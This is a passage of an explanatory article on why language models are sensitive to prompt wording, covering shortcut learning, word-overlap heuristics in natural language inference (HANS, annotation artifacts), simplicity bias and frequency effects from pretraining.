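# Reliance on surface heuristics as an explanation of language model prompt sensitivity

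## What does it mean to say that a language model answers from surface cues?

A language model is a program that learns to predict text, and a prompt is the text people write to ask it a question. A model is prompt-sensitive if its answers change when the wording or format of the prompt changes but the task does not. One explanation is that models answer many questions from shallow features of the text, such as the words two sentences share, without working out how the parts of the question fit together.

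Natural language inference (NLI) supplies a simple example. NLI is the task of judging whether a first sentence, the premise, entails a second, the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, which introduced a test set called HANS for such cases, use this pair:

> Premise: The judge was paid by the actor.
> Hypothesis: The actor paid the judge.

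The premise entails the hypothesis. If the two people trade places in the premise, it becomes "The actor was paid by the judge." Every word of the hypothesis still appears in the premise, but the hypothesis no longer follows. (The actor might also have paid the judge on another occasion. McCoy and colleagues found the line between "contradicts" and "leaves open" unclear in such cases and merged the two into "does not entail".) The hypothesis could instead be reworded as "The performer compensated a jurist", which follows from the original premise but shares only the word "the" with it.

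The task structure of a question is the set of relations that determine its correct answer. Here the relation is who paid whom. The shared words are a surface cue, a feature of the text that a model can detect without working out the task. *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (Du, He and colleagues, 2022), a review that deals mostly with models of under a billion parameters, lists several others: the position of the answer in a passage, the style of the writing, and negation words such as "never", which push NLI models towards "contradicts".

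A surface heuristic, or shortcut, is a rule that leads from a surface cue to an answer. It is often right, but fails when the cue does not match the structure of the task. One such rule is "If all the words of the hypothesis appear in the premise, answer 'entails'." *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts for machine learning in general as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks and fail under more challenging conditions. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024) applies the term to models that learn a task from examples in the prompt. It matters that the rule is often right, because a rule that failed on ordinary test questions would not persist.

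Researchers use "prompt sensitivity" to mean different things. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, use it to mean how strongly a model's output depends on the exact wording of the prompt. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, use it to mean a change in performance when the prompt is paraphrased. These measures can give different results. If an edit turns ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right, accuracy stays the same even though twenty answers have changed. Scoring can also make a model look more sensitive than it is. Hua and colleagues found that rigid scoring often marks a correct reply wrong because the model phrased it unexpectedly, so a score can change even when the model's answer is still correct.

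The definition also says that the task does not change. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) uses a workable test for this, counting an edit as preserving meaning if it leaves the expected answer unchanged and removes no information that the question needs. This is usefully looser than strict synonymy, since it allows "the judge" to be replaced with "a jurist", which is vaguer but preserves the entailment.

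### Three claims that can fail separately

To say that reliance on a surface heuristic explains some case of prompt sensitivity is to make three claims.

1. In the training data, the cue predicted the answer.
2. The model's answer depends on the cue.
3. The rewording changed the cue and left the task structure alone, or changed the task structure and left the cue alone.

If the cue predicted the answer in the training data, and the task itself does not require that link, the link is a spurious correlation. Anyone with the training set could look for one by counting, without running a model.

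A model may not use a cue even when that cue predicts the right answer in its training data. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left of the image, and the moons were at the top left or bottom right. The moons were also smaller, so the network could have told the two apart by shape, number of white pixels, or location. It learned location even though size also predicted the answer, and its performance fell to chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere. A convolutional network, which applies the same detectors across the whole image, could not have learned the location rule from the same pictures. Showing that a model depends on a cue therefore requires an intervention, such as changing the word overlap while keeping who paid whom the same, and checking whether the answer changes.

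The claim about the rewording, which concerns the two prompts, is the easiest to skip. *perturber* (2026), which describes a tool for making harmless edits to text, reports correct answers that turned wrong after edits as slight as a doubled space. Doubling a space leaves word overlap unchanged, so a word-overlap heuristic cannot explain that flip, however heavily the model relies on overlap elsewhere. Some other cue might explain it, or the cause might not be a cue.

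The opposite danger is that a supposed paraphrase changes the question. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, warned that most edits to a sentence change its meaning. Romanou and colleagues used a language model to check their edits, and had three expert annotators label samples of the riskiest kinds, such as typos and dropped words. The edits kept all the crucial information in 99.8% of the judged cases.

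### Why one heuristic produces two opposite errors

If a model's answer depends only on a surface cue, that dependence can produce two opposite kinds of error. The first is oversensitivity, where an edit changes the cue but not the task structure, and the model's answer changes even though the correct answer hasn't. The second is overstability, where an edit changes the task structure and the correct answer but not the cue, so the model's answer stays the same.

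Oversensitivity shows up only if the edit pushes the cue past the point where the rule switches its answer. Overstability doesn't depend on this, because a rule that doesn't use information about who paid whom must give the same answer when the two trade places. Finding both errors together also helps rule out random guessing and constant answers. A model that guessed at random would flip under harmless rewording but would not reliably answer "entails" on pairs with swapped roles, while a model that always answered "entails" would miss every swap but never flip.

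Jia and Liang applied this contrast to reading comprehension, where a system must find the answer to a question in a paragraph. They appended a decoy sentence that resembled the question without answering it. For a question about where Tesla moved in 1880, the decoy could be "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881." Across sixteen systems, the average F1 score, which measures how closely the system's answer matches the correct one, fell from 75% to 36%. They called the weakness overstability because the systems treated a sentence with altered names and dates as if it still answered the question. But the decoy also changed the systems' answers without changing the correct one, which is oversensitivity by the definitions above. The same keyword matching can therefore be given either label, depending on which two texts one compares.

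In *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models*, Niu and Bansal (2018) found both errors in a single chatbot, whose replies got worse when the input was paraphrased but were little affected when it was negated. They tested chatbots that give technical support for the Ubuntu operating system, using some edits that should not change the reply (such as paraphrasing or dropping a "the") and others that should (such as turning "install" into "uninstall" or adding "not"). One measure compared the technical verbs in the chatbot's reply with those in the original human reply. Machine-written paraphrases cut one model's score from 5.94 to 4.25. Negating the main verb of the input should also have lowered the score, because the original reply no longer fitted, but it stayed at 6.06.

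That result does not prove that one heuristic produced both numbers, and the paraphrasing program may have garbled some of the inputs. But *AES Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive* (2021) reports the same pattern in automated essay scoring. Expert raters often could not understand the altered essays in its overstability tests. In NLI itself, *Semantic Sensitivities and Inconsistent Predictions* (Arakelyan, Liu and Augenstein, 2024) reports that models change their verdicts after small rewordings that preserve the meaning.

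### A toy rule, and why reliance comes in degrees

So far the imaginary model has ignored task structure completely. Real ones need not. Here is an invented scoring rule, for illustration only, that takes some account of both:

score = 3 × (share of hypothesis words found in the premise) − (1 if the roles are swapped) − 1

The rule answers "entails" when the score is above zero. Applied to the judge and the actor, it gives:

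| Premise | Hypothesis | Overlap | Score | Rule's answer | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The judge was paid by the actor | The actor paid the judge | 1.0 | 2 | entails | yes |
| The actor was paid by the judge | The actor paid the judge | 1.0 | 1 | entails | no (overstable) |
| The judge was paid by the actor | The performer compensated a jurist | 0.2 | −0.4 | does not entail | no (oversensitive) |
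| The judge was paid by the actor | The performer compensated the judge | 0.6 | 0.8 | entails | yes |
| The actor was paid by the judge | The performer compensated the judge | 0.6 | −0.2 | does not entail | yes |

The rule always subtracts a point for a swap, but at full overlap this is not enough to change the answer. The rule accepts a valid pair whenever the overlap exceeds one third, and a swapped pair whenever it exceeds two thirds. Between those values it gets both kinds of pair right, as the last two rows show, and someone who tested it only with wordings in that range would conclude that it understands who paid whom. Raising the penalty for a swap to 2 would eliminate the overstability, but the rule would still reject the valid pair about the performer and the jurist.

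Real models behave much like this. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, asked seven open-weight models (which anyone can download and inspect) whether to walk or drive to a car wash, and varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. The right answer is always to drive, because the car has to be there. For comparison, they also asked about a trip to a coffee shop, where the answer should depend on distance. At each distance, they measured how strongly the model favoured "walk" over "drive", in log-odds.

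In all seven models, the car-wash curve had much the same shape as the coffee-shop curve (correlations of 0.80 to 0.97) but was lower by a roughly constant amount, from 2.0 to 10.1 log-odds depending on the model. If the need for the car had governed the decision, the car-wash curve would have been more or less flat and on the "drive" side at every distance. Distance corresponds to word overlap in the toy rule, and the need for the car corresponds to the one-point penalty. Six of the seven models recommended walking at short range. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, recommended driving at every distance because its preference for walking was weak even for a coffee 10 metres away, and a modest shift was enough to reverse it.

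Li and colleagues make claims only about behaviour. "Answers from surface cues" is also best read as a claim about behaviour, namely that the answer changes when the cue does, and by how much. This leaves open what the network computes to produce the answer.

### Rival explanations

A model's answer can change when a prompt is reworded for reasons other than a surface heuristic. The prompt may be ambiguous, with two reasonable readings that have different answers, and the new wording may favour the other reading. It may also be underspecified, leaving out what the task is or which answers are valid. In *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026) find this fault in many of the prompts that sensitivity studies use. Models read text as tokens, chunks from a fixed vocabulary, and the way a word splits into tokens may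 itself affect the answer. *Broken Words, Broken Performance* (2025) links split words to worse results. In *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, Ghosh and Jyothi (2026) changed performance by splitting the same text differently.

Two answers may also be nearly tied in the model's probabilities, so that almost any slight change to the prompt changes which one it gives. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026), a study of French inputs, reports that flips from right to wrong are concentrated in such cases. Romanou and colleagues raise the possibility that training has fitted the model to the layout of popular benchmarks, so that an unfamiliar layout lowers its accuracy. Finally, a model that samples its replies at random can answer the same prompt differently each time, and one run per wording is not enough to distinguish this noise from an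 effect of the wording.

Some of these rival explanations can be true alongside a heuristic. In the toy rule, the pair about the performer and the jurist fails by 0.4 on a scale from −2 to 2. That is close to a tie, and the missing words produced the wrong answer, so "nearly tied" and "relied on overlap" both describe the flip correctly. Most of them, though, explain why an answer would change, and offer no obvious reason for a model to keep answering "entails" after the judge and the actor have swapped places.

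## Why would training lead a model to rely on surface cues?

Training adjusts a model's parameters in small steps to reduce its average error on the training examples. If a word-overlap rule already gets nearly all of those examples right, learning who paid whom would reduce the error only on the few exceptions.

McCoy and colleagues counted the exceptions to three versions of the rule in MNLI, a crowdsourced training set for natural language inference. The broadest is the word-overlap rule from the judge and actor example. A narrower version also requires the shared words to form an unbroken stretch of the premise. The narrowest requires them to form a complete grammatical unit, such as a whole clause.

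| Version of the rule | Pairs that support it | Pairs that contradict it | Share it gets right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All words shared | 2,158 | 261 | 89.2% |
| Contiguous fragment | 1,274 | 72 | 94.7% |
| Whole clause | 1,004 | 58 | 94.5% |

Each row includes the pairs in the rows below it, so subtracting the second row from the first leaves the pairs whose hypothesis reuses the premise's words but not as one continuous stretch. These are the pairs in which the judge and the actor could trade places. The rule is least accurate here, but it is still right in 884 cases and wrong in 189, an accuracy of 82.4%.

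The count of 261 exceptions overstates how much evidence the training set contains against relying on surface cues. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could handle these with a second surface heuristic, answering "contradicts" whenever only the premise contains a negation. If this rule spoiled none of the pairs that overlap gets right, the two rules together would be correct on 94.7% of the 2,419 pairs, without using any information about who did what.

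### How strongly the exceptions count

A typical training loss for each example is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the correct label. Suppose a model gives "entails" a probability of 99% whenever all the words are shared, and treat the other two labels as one. Its loss is 0.01 on each pair that follows this rule and 4.6 on each exception, for an average of 0.51. Lowering its confidence to 89% brings the average down to 0.34, so the exceptions make the model less sure of the rule. To get much below 0.34, it must tell the exceptions apart from the other pairs, and the possible gain comes from a few hundred pairs that break the rule in various ways.

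Models do learn some exceptions. In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) trained BERT-base, an early language model, on MNLI and tested it on pairs from MNLI's development set in which more than 80% of the hypothesis words also appeared in the premise. BERT-base was right on 96.4% of the entailed pairs and 82.5% of the others, so it was not just answering "entails" whenever overlap was high. It did far worse on HANS, where the exceptions depend on constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as the passive. This is what we would expect if models learn an exception only when the training set has enough examples of it.

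### Testing whether a cue predicts the label

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, proposed a general test for cues of this kind. They start from a strict ideal, a task in which no single feature tells you anything about the label on its own, and they call such a task a competency problem. The test measures how far a dataset departs from that ideal:

z = (p − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

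Here n is the number of examples that contain the cue, p is the share of them with a given label, and p₀ is the expected share if the cue carried no information. With three labels, p₀ is 1/3. For the overlap rule, p is 0.892 and n is 2,419, so the numerator is 0.559, the denominator is 0.0096, and z is about 58.

Gardner and colleagues applied the test to single words in SNLI, another inference dataset, so using it on word overlap goes beyond what they did. They tested 28,000 words and corrected for the number of tests, so a word needed a z-score of about 5 to count as significant.

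A weak cue can have a large z, because z also grows with the number of examples. A word that appeared in 100,000 pairs, 35% of them with the same label, would have a z of 11, although 35% is barely above chance. Weak cues can still affect a model. Gardner and colleagues took a model trained on SNLI and tested it on single words, leaving the other sentence empty. High-z words raised the model's probability for the associated label by about 8 to 15 percentage points on average, compared with low-z words.

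Collecting more data in the same way does not weaken the correlation between a cue and a label. Suppose there are two labels, and dataset builders discard a fraction r of the examples in which a cue appears with one of them. Gardner and colleagues show that the cue then appears with the other label in 1/(2 − r) of the remaining cases. If they discard half of those examples, the share is two thirds whether the dataset has a thousand examples or a million, though the z-statistic is higher in the larger dataset.

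### Some of these correlations are legitimate

Gardner and colleagues hold that in language understanding every correlation between a single feature and a label is spurious. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that this treats very different correlations as the same. Suppose reviewers like pizza, so that both "pizza" and "amazing" go with positive reviews. Changing "the pizza was amazing" to "the movie was amazing" doesn't change the sentiment, while changing it to "the pizza was greasy" reverses it. Eisenstein also shows that removing every such correlation from a toy grammar of reviews would require writers, among other things, to use negated and plain sentences equally often in both positive and negative reviews. Because real writers don't do this, a big enough dataset will show a correlation between nearly every word and the label, and someone who knows the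 task has to decide which correlations matter.

Joshi and colleagues distinguish features by two probabilities. A feature's probability of necessity is the chance that the label would change if the feature did. Its probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example with a different label would produce the label in question. A director's name in a film review has a low probability of both. The word "not" and word overlap each have a high probability of necessity and a low probability of sufficiency. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the doctor", but replacing "doctor" with "teacher" in the hypothesis reduces the overlap and removes the entailment.

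This objection seems right about overlap. A perfect reader would also treat shared words as evidence, so a z of 58 shows that overlap predicted the answer in training, but only the part of that link created by how people built the dataset is spurious. McCoy and colleagues conjecture that crowdsourcing of the kind used for MNLI generally yields few pairs where overlap points to the wrong answer. A model trained on such data can learn to treat overlap as enough to decide the answer.

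### Easy features can displace better ones

Counts alone do not determine which cue a model will use, as the example of the stars and moons showed. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) therefore distinguishes a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it from the input).

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built a dataset in which the easiest feature to use was the least reliable. Each example was a list of 50 numbers with one of two labels. For one of the numbers, a single cut-off gave the right label 95% of the time. Each of the other 49 predicted the label perfectly, but the label alternated across seven bands of values, so a network needed six cut-offs to use it.

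Small networks trained on the 49 banded numbers alone got every new example right, but networks trained on all 50 numbers scored only about 95%. When Shah and colleagues shuffled the easy number among the examples, accuracy fell to chance. Shuffling the other 49 did not change it. The networks relied on the one imperfect feature and did not use the 49 perfect ones, and an extensive search over training settings did not fix this.

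The tendency of standard training to find simple rules is known as simplicity bias. The easy feature here was 95% reliable, about the same as the contiguous-fragment rule in MNLI. The networks reached 98% or more on the training examples, so they had apparently memorised many of the exceptions to the easy rule without learning the bands that would have explained them.

Hermann and colleagues varied a feature's predictivity and availability independently. In one set of runs, the better feature was 90% predictive and the shortcut 85%, but they scaled up the shortcut's signal 64-fold. The networks relied on the shortcut more than the statistically best classifier would. Linear models showed little of this bias, one nonlinear layer was enough to produce it, and extra depth increased it. Outside such controlled data, predictivity and availability may be hard to separate. *Shortcut Features as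 Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a shortcut's measured availability rose as its correlation with the true label increased.

None of these experiments used text. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that earlier demonstrations relied on semi-synthetic data because the field had no general definition of a feature. Applying the result to word overlap is therefore an inference, but a plausible one, because a model can find shared words by matching them one at a time, whereas working out who paid whom requires combining the verb's form with the positions of both names. Making the grammar easier to extract also seems to have helped on HANS, where a model given a parse of each sentence did better on the fragment and clause exceptions than two others trained on the same MNLI pairs without one.

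### What takes the place of labels in pretraining

Much of a large language model's training is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word in ordinary text. This text has no labels such as "entails" whose frequencies the model could learn, but some words, phrases and whole tasks still appear in it far more often than others.

In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) tested whether models do arithmetic better with numbers that appear more often in their training text. They counted how often each number occurred in the public training text of GPT-J-6B and two smaller models. A model that had learned to multiply should do about as well with 23 as with 24, but GPT-J's accuracy on the two differed by more than 20 percentage points.

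With two worked examples in the prompt, GPT-J got 35.9% of multiplication problems right. Its accuracy was 77.6 percentage points higher when the first operand was among the most frequent tenth in the training text than when it was among the least frequent tenth. On addition problems, it got 88.2% right and the gap was 16.8 points. Even the rarer numbers appeared millions of times in the training text. The gap vanished when GPT-J converted decades into years with eight or more worked examples, perhaps because putting a zero on the end works for any number.

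Razeghi and colleagues say they are not making a causal claim. Small numbers, for example, are probably both more common in text and easier to multiply. Ruling out difficulty as the explanation requires comparing equally difficult problems that differ only in frequency.

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) made several such comparisons in *Embers of Autoregression*, giving eleven tasks to the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Most of the tasks had a simple procedure that works equally well on any input. Examples include reversing a list of words and decoding rot-13, a cipher that shifts each letter 13 places in the alphabet.

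To vary how likely the correct answer was, they took 100 sentences from a news site, replaced some words with improbable but grammatical ones, and then shuffled the words of the result. "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" and then "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" For acronyms, they compared common words with rare ones. GPT-4's accuracy was as follows:

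| Task | Likely answer | Unlikely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Decode rot-13 | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | 97% | 53% |
| Translate Pig Latin into English | 83% | 28% |
| Form an acronym from first letters | 76% | 67% |

The explanation that the *Embers* study offers uses Bayes' rule:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

Only one sentence can have produced a given cipher text, so the first factor on the right should be enough to identify it. But if a model has learned the cipher imperfectly, several sentences remain possible, and the second factor favours the most ordinary one. This account describes the model's behaviour and does not require the model to compute either factor. It also predicts which mistakes the model will make. When the correct decoding ended in "a bridge of their owl", GPT-4 wrote "own" instead of "owl". Across a set of sentences, each with one such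 odd word, both models produced the ordinary version more often than the correct one.

How often a task appears in text also mattered. GPT-4 decoded 82% of sentences when the cipher moved letters by one place and 76% when it moved them by three, but only 2% when it moved them by two, a shift that is rare in online text. It sorted words with 80% accuracy in alphabetical order and 32% in reverse. It sorted numbers almost equally well in ascending and descending order (82% and 80%), orders that appear about equally often in text, so reversal alone doesn't explain the gap for words. To test counting, McCoy and colleagues compared list lengths whose numbers are common in text with neighbouring lengths whose numbers are not, keeping the average length equal. Both models counted the common lengths more accurately. This is stronger evidence than a correlation alone, although nobody retrained a model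 on altered text.

The figures are from 2023. The study mostly used plain prompts without step-by-step working, and it claimed that unlikely cases are harder for models, not that models cannot do them. It also left out instruction tuning, the later training that makes a model follow requests, conjecturing that the much longer pretraining phase matters more.

Rewording a question changes how likely the input is but usually leaves the correct answer the same. The most relevant result for prompt sensitivity is therefore the effect of input likelihood, which is one of the weaker findings. When McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to encode sentences in rot-13, its accuracy was 21% for likely sentences and 11% for unlikely ones. GPT-3.5 showed no significant difference.

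## What did the studies of natural language inference find?

A count of training examples can show that a cue was available to a model, but not that the model used it. From 2018 onwards, researchers used NLI to test whether models relied on such cues. The earliest studies tested networks that learned only from NLI data. Later studies mostly used BERT or its successors, which researchers fine-tune (train further) on a particular task after pretraining. These models are much weaker than those of 2026 and their scores are out of date, but the logic of the tests applies to any model.

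### Predicting the label without the premise

To build SNLI and MNLI, researchers showed crowd workers a premise and asked them to write three hypotheses, one for each label. SNLI's instructions gave the example premise "Two dogs are running through a field." The example hypotheses were that there are animals outdoors (entailment), that some puppies are running to catch a stick (neutral), and that the pets are on a couch (contradiction).

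Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, conjectured that workers fell back on habits like these to write quickly, and that the habits left clues to the label. They trained fastText, a simple classifier that uses only words and short sequences of characters or words, to predict the label from the hypothesis alone. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same kind of test on ten datasets with a neural network. If the hypotheses contained no clues, neither classifier should have beaten the majority baseline, which always gives the most common label. Both beat it easily on the two crowdsourced datasets:

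| Dataset | Majority baseline | Gururangan and colleagues | Poliak and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34% | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| MNLI, same genres as in training | 35% | 53.9% | 55.5% |
| MNLI, new genres | 35% | 52.3% | 55.2% |

Poliak and colleagues' classifier beat the baseline on six of the ten datasets. On the other four, it gave the most common label every time.

Many of the clues were single words. Poliak and colleagues counted 52 occurrences of "Nobody" in SNLI, all of them in contradictions, and 108 of "sleeping", 88% of them in contradictions. SNLI's premises are photo captions, which usually describe someone doing something, so an easy way to contradict one is to say that the person is sleeping. "Cat" was also associated with contradiction, probably because so many of the photos showed dogs. Entailed hypotheses tended to use general words such as "animal" and "instrument",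 and neutral ones added details that the premise didn't mention, with words such as "tall" and "because". Length was also a clue. Gururangan and colleagues found that about half of the SNLI hypotheses with 12 or more words were neutral, and that a similar share of those with five or fewer were entailed.

In the FN+ dataset, the clue seems to have been bad grammar. Its builders replaced one word in each sentence with a supposed paraphrase, and bad replacements produced sentences such as "That is the way the system creations". Among 50 hypotheses the classifier correctly marked as entailed, 88% were grammatical, compared with 20% among 50 it correctly marked as not entailed.

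A high score without the premise doesn't always mean the dataset has a flaw of this kind. On SPR, a dataset about the properties of people and things in an event, Poliak and colleagues' classifier got 86.6%, beating the best published result of 80.6%. It did so partly by learning that experts are sentient and campaigns are not, which is knowledge about the world. But because such knowledge can help a classifier answer without the premise, the dataset is a poor test of inference from a premise.

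### Did models that saw the premise ignore it?

The success of a classifier that sees only the hypothesis shows that the dataset can be partly solved without the premise. A different model, trained on both sentences, might use the same clues, or it might learn to compare the sentences.

Gururangan and colleagues tried to close this gap by calling a test item "easy" if fastText had got it right from the hypothesis alone, and "hard" otherwise. They then tested three leading NLI models on full pairs. The best of them, DIIN, got 93.4% of the easy SNLI items right and 72.7% of the hard ones. On MNLI's familiar genres, the figures were 87.6% and 64.1%. They concluded that such models rely heavily on clues in the hypothesis. The difference fits that conclusion, but the clues that fastText used led to the wrong answer on every hard item, so DIIN must have used something else to get most of them right.

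Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested reliance by editing the premise. They chose 300 SNLI items that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-based model had labeled correctly, and rewrote each premise so that the correct label changed while the hypothesis stayed the same. For the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert," the original premise had her walking the ox through a green field, and the new one had her riding it across the Sahara.

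A model that ignored the premise would have kept its old answer. RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, gave the correct new label in 76% to 90% of cases for five of the six possible label changes, so it was clearly using the premise. When the label changed from neutral to entailment, it was right only 42% of the time. It used the premise less reliably on these items than on ordinary ones, averaging 73% over the six changes compared with 91% on the ordinary SNLI test.

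Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, automated this kind of test by replacing each premise with one from a random other item. The new premise is usually unrelated to the hypothesis, so the right label is almost always neutral. They counted how often a model changed its answer on pairs it had originally labelled "entails" or "contradicts". Models fine-tuned on RTE, an older NLI dataset, changed their answer 97% to 100% of the time, compared with 47% to 82% for models fine-tuned on MNLI. In the remaining cases, the model showed overstability by keeping its answer despite the change of premise.

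The difference between RTE and MNLI suggests that reliance on the hypothesis depends on the training data. But models do not always rely on strong clues in a dataset. In SQuAD 2.0, a reading comprehension dataset, a model could often find the answer from part of the input, yet models trained on the full input changed their answers more than 97% of the time. Examples in a prompt could also increase reliance on part of the input. GPT-3 changed its answer on 93% of MNLI pairs with no worked examples in its prompt, but on only 62% with nine.

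Deleting the premise at test time is simpler but harder to interpret. *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020) reports that BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet performed at the majority baseline without a premise, and presents this as a sign that the models were not exploiting clues in the hypothesis. But Elazar and colleagues point out that a model may behave differently on an incomplete input simply because it never saw one in training.

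A hypothesis-only classifier can also fail on a dataset that is full of clues. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) showed this in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* with a version of SNLI that repeated each hypothesis three times, each time with a different label and with that label as the premise. A hypothesis-only model could do no better than chance, while a model given the premise could score 100% without any inference. Feng et al. also found subtler cases in the real SNLI, where adding only the last noun of the premise raised a hypothesis-only model's accuracy from 70.1% to 74.6%. For example, given "The young boy is crying" and the word "camera", the model correctly predicted "contradicts", apparently because people in photo captions tend to smile at the camera.

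Replacing the premise at random also fails to detect reliance on word overlap. Two unrelated sentences share few words, so a model that relied entirely on overlap would correctly stop answering "entails" and pass the test. Detecting this heuristic requires sentence pairs with high overlap and no entailment.

### HANS: testing the overlap heuristic directly

HANS consists of such pairs, together with matching pairs where overlap gives the right answer. It targets the three versions of the overlap rule whose exceptions McCoy and colleagues had counted in MNLI. They call these the lexical overlap, subsequence and constituent heuristics:

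| Heuristic | Shared words | A pair it gets right | A pair it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | Anywhere in the premise | The lawyer was advised by the actor → The actor advised the lawyer | The doctors visited the lawyer → The lawyer visited the doctors |
| Subsequence | One unbroken stretch | Angry tourists helped the lawyer → Tourists helped the lawyer | The senator near the lawyer danced → The lawyer danced |
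| Constituent | A complete grammatical unit | The lawyer knew that the judges shouted → The judges shouted | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist → The actor slept |

For each heuristic, McCoy and colleagues wrote five templates where it gives the right answer and five where it fails. In one template for the subsequence heuristic, the premise says that a person near or beside another person did something, and the hypothesis says that the other person did it, as in the example of the senator and the lawyer. They generated 1,000 pairs from each template, or 10,000 per heuristic. No pair written for a broader heuristic also fit a narrower one.

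They trained four models on MNLI. DA, the Decomposable Attention model, matches words between the sentences without any information about their order. ESIM reads the words in sequence, and SPINN combines them according to a parse of the sentence. The fourth was BERT-base. Where the heuristic was right, all four models scored between 93% and 100%. Where it was wrong, they mostly scored below 10%, although guessing would have given 50%:

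| Model | Ordinary MNLI test | Lexical overlap fails | Subsequence fails | Constituent fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| ESIM | 77% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| SPINN | 67% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| BERT | 84% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

Splitting the HANS results by correct answer shows that BERT labeled almost every example "entails". Its overall accuracy of about 55% would, on its own, look like guessing.

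BERT's 16% on lexical overlap is an average of very different results. It was right on 39% of the pairs with conjunctions, such as "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor". It got 0% both on pairs where the subject and object swapped places and on passives where the second sentence named the wrong person as doing the action. It got essentially all the valid passives right, so for pairs like the one about the judge and the actor, it gave the same answer regardless of who had paid whom.

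Part of the 39% may also reflect a general tendency to reject pairs with conjunctions, since BERT wrongly rejected 23% of the valid pairs that contained them. It did better with clauses after words such as "if" and "unless", correctly rejecting about half of the pairs that treated such a clause as fact while still accepting the valid pairs with "because". But it never rejected the inference from "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced" to "The lawyer danced".

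### Are the test sentences fair?

Sentences built from templates can be odd, and a model might fail on them for that reason, so McCoy and colleagues chose nouns and verbs that combine plausibly. This ruled out pairs like "The student read the book" and "The book read the student", where a model could reject the hypothesis as absurd without using the premise. Some pairs depend on knowing that a verb such as "believed" can introduce a clause. For these, the researchers used only verbs that appeared at least 50 times in each relevant construction in MNLI's training set.

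Some labels are also open to dispute, which is why HANS merges "contradicts" and "leaves open". The merging doesn't explain the low scores, because results were similar when models were trained on merged labels and when their scores for the two labels were added together. Three linguists who didn't know the test agreed with 97% of the labels in a sample.

These controls don't fully address the concern about unnatural sentences. Every pair in HANS has complete overlap, so a model that answered "entails" whenever a sentence looked strange would get the same scores as one that relied on overlap. Other evidence makes overlap the better explanation. *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* (2018) describes a test that adds "and true is true" to the hypotheses of real MNLI pairs. This lowers the overlap without changing the correct label, and McCoy and colleagues cite the study as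 further evidence that NLI models use overlap. Some natural MNLI items also support this explanation. In one, a man leaves one horse behind and borrows another from his uncle, and the hypothesis swaps the horses' names. All 100 BERT models in a later study got it wrong.

But Joshi and colleagues tested high-overlap pairs from MNLI itself and found that the failure is much milder on natural text. HANS scores therefore do not measure how often BERT errs on ordinary sentences.

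### Was the training data to blame?

DA has no information about word order, so it could not have learned from any training set to distinguish a sentence from one with its subject and object swapped. McCoy and colleagues explain BERT's failure differently. They cite Goldberg (2019), which found that the same version of BERT was good at matching verbs to their subjects, a task that requires telling subjects from objects. They thought fine-tuning on MNLI, which is far smaller than BERT's pretraining data, was unlikely to have removed this ability. They thought it more likely that BERT could tell subjects from objects but had not learned from MNLI, which has only 261 exceptions to the overlap rule, that the difference matters for inference.

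Two other results support this. SPINN did better than DA and ESIM on the subsequence and constituent exceptions, which suggests that MNLI contains some evidence against the heuristics for a model that can use it. When McCoy and colleagues added HANS-like examples to the training set, BERT and ESIM scored almost perfectly on HANS. The evidence therefore suggests that the training data is a large part of the cause. It doesn't show whether BERT's small advantage over the other models came from its architecture or its pretraining.

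### The same training can produce different heuristics

Training data alone doesn't determine the outcome, however. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI 100 times, using the same pretrained weights and the same examples each time. The runs differed only in the random seed, which set the order of the examples and the starting weights of the small classifier on top of BERT.

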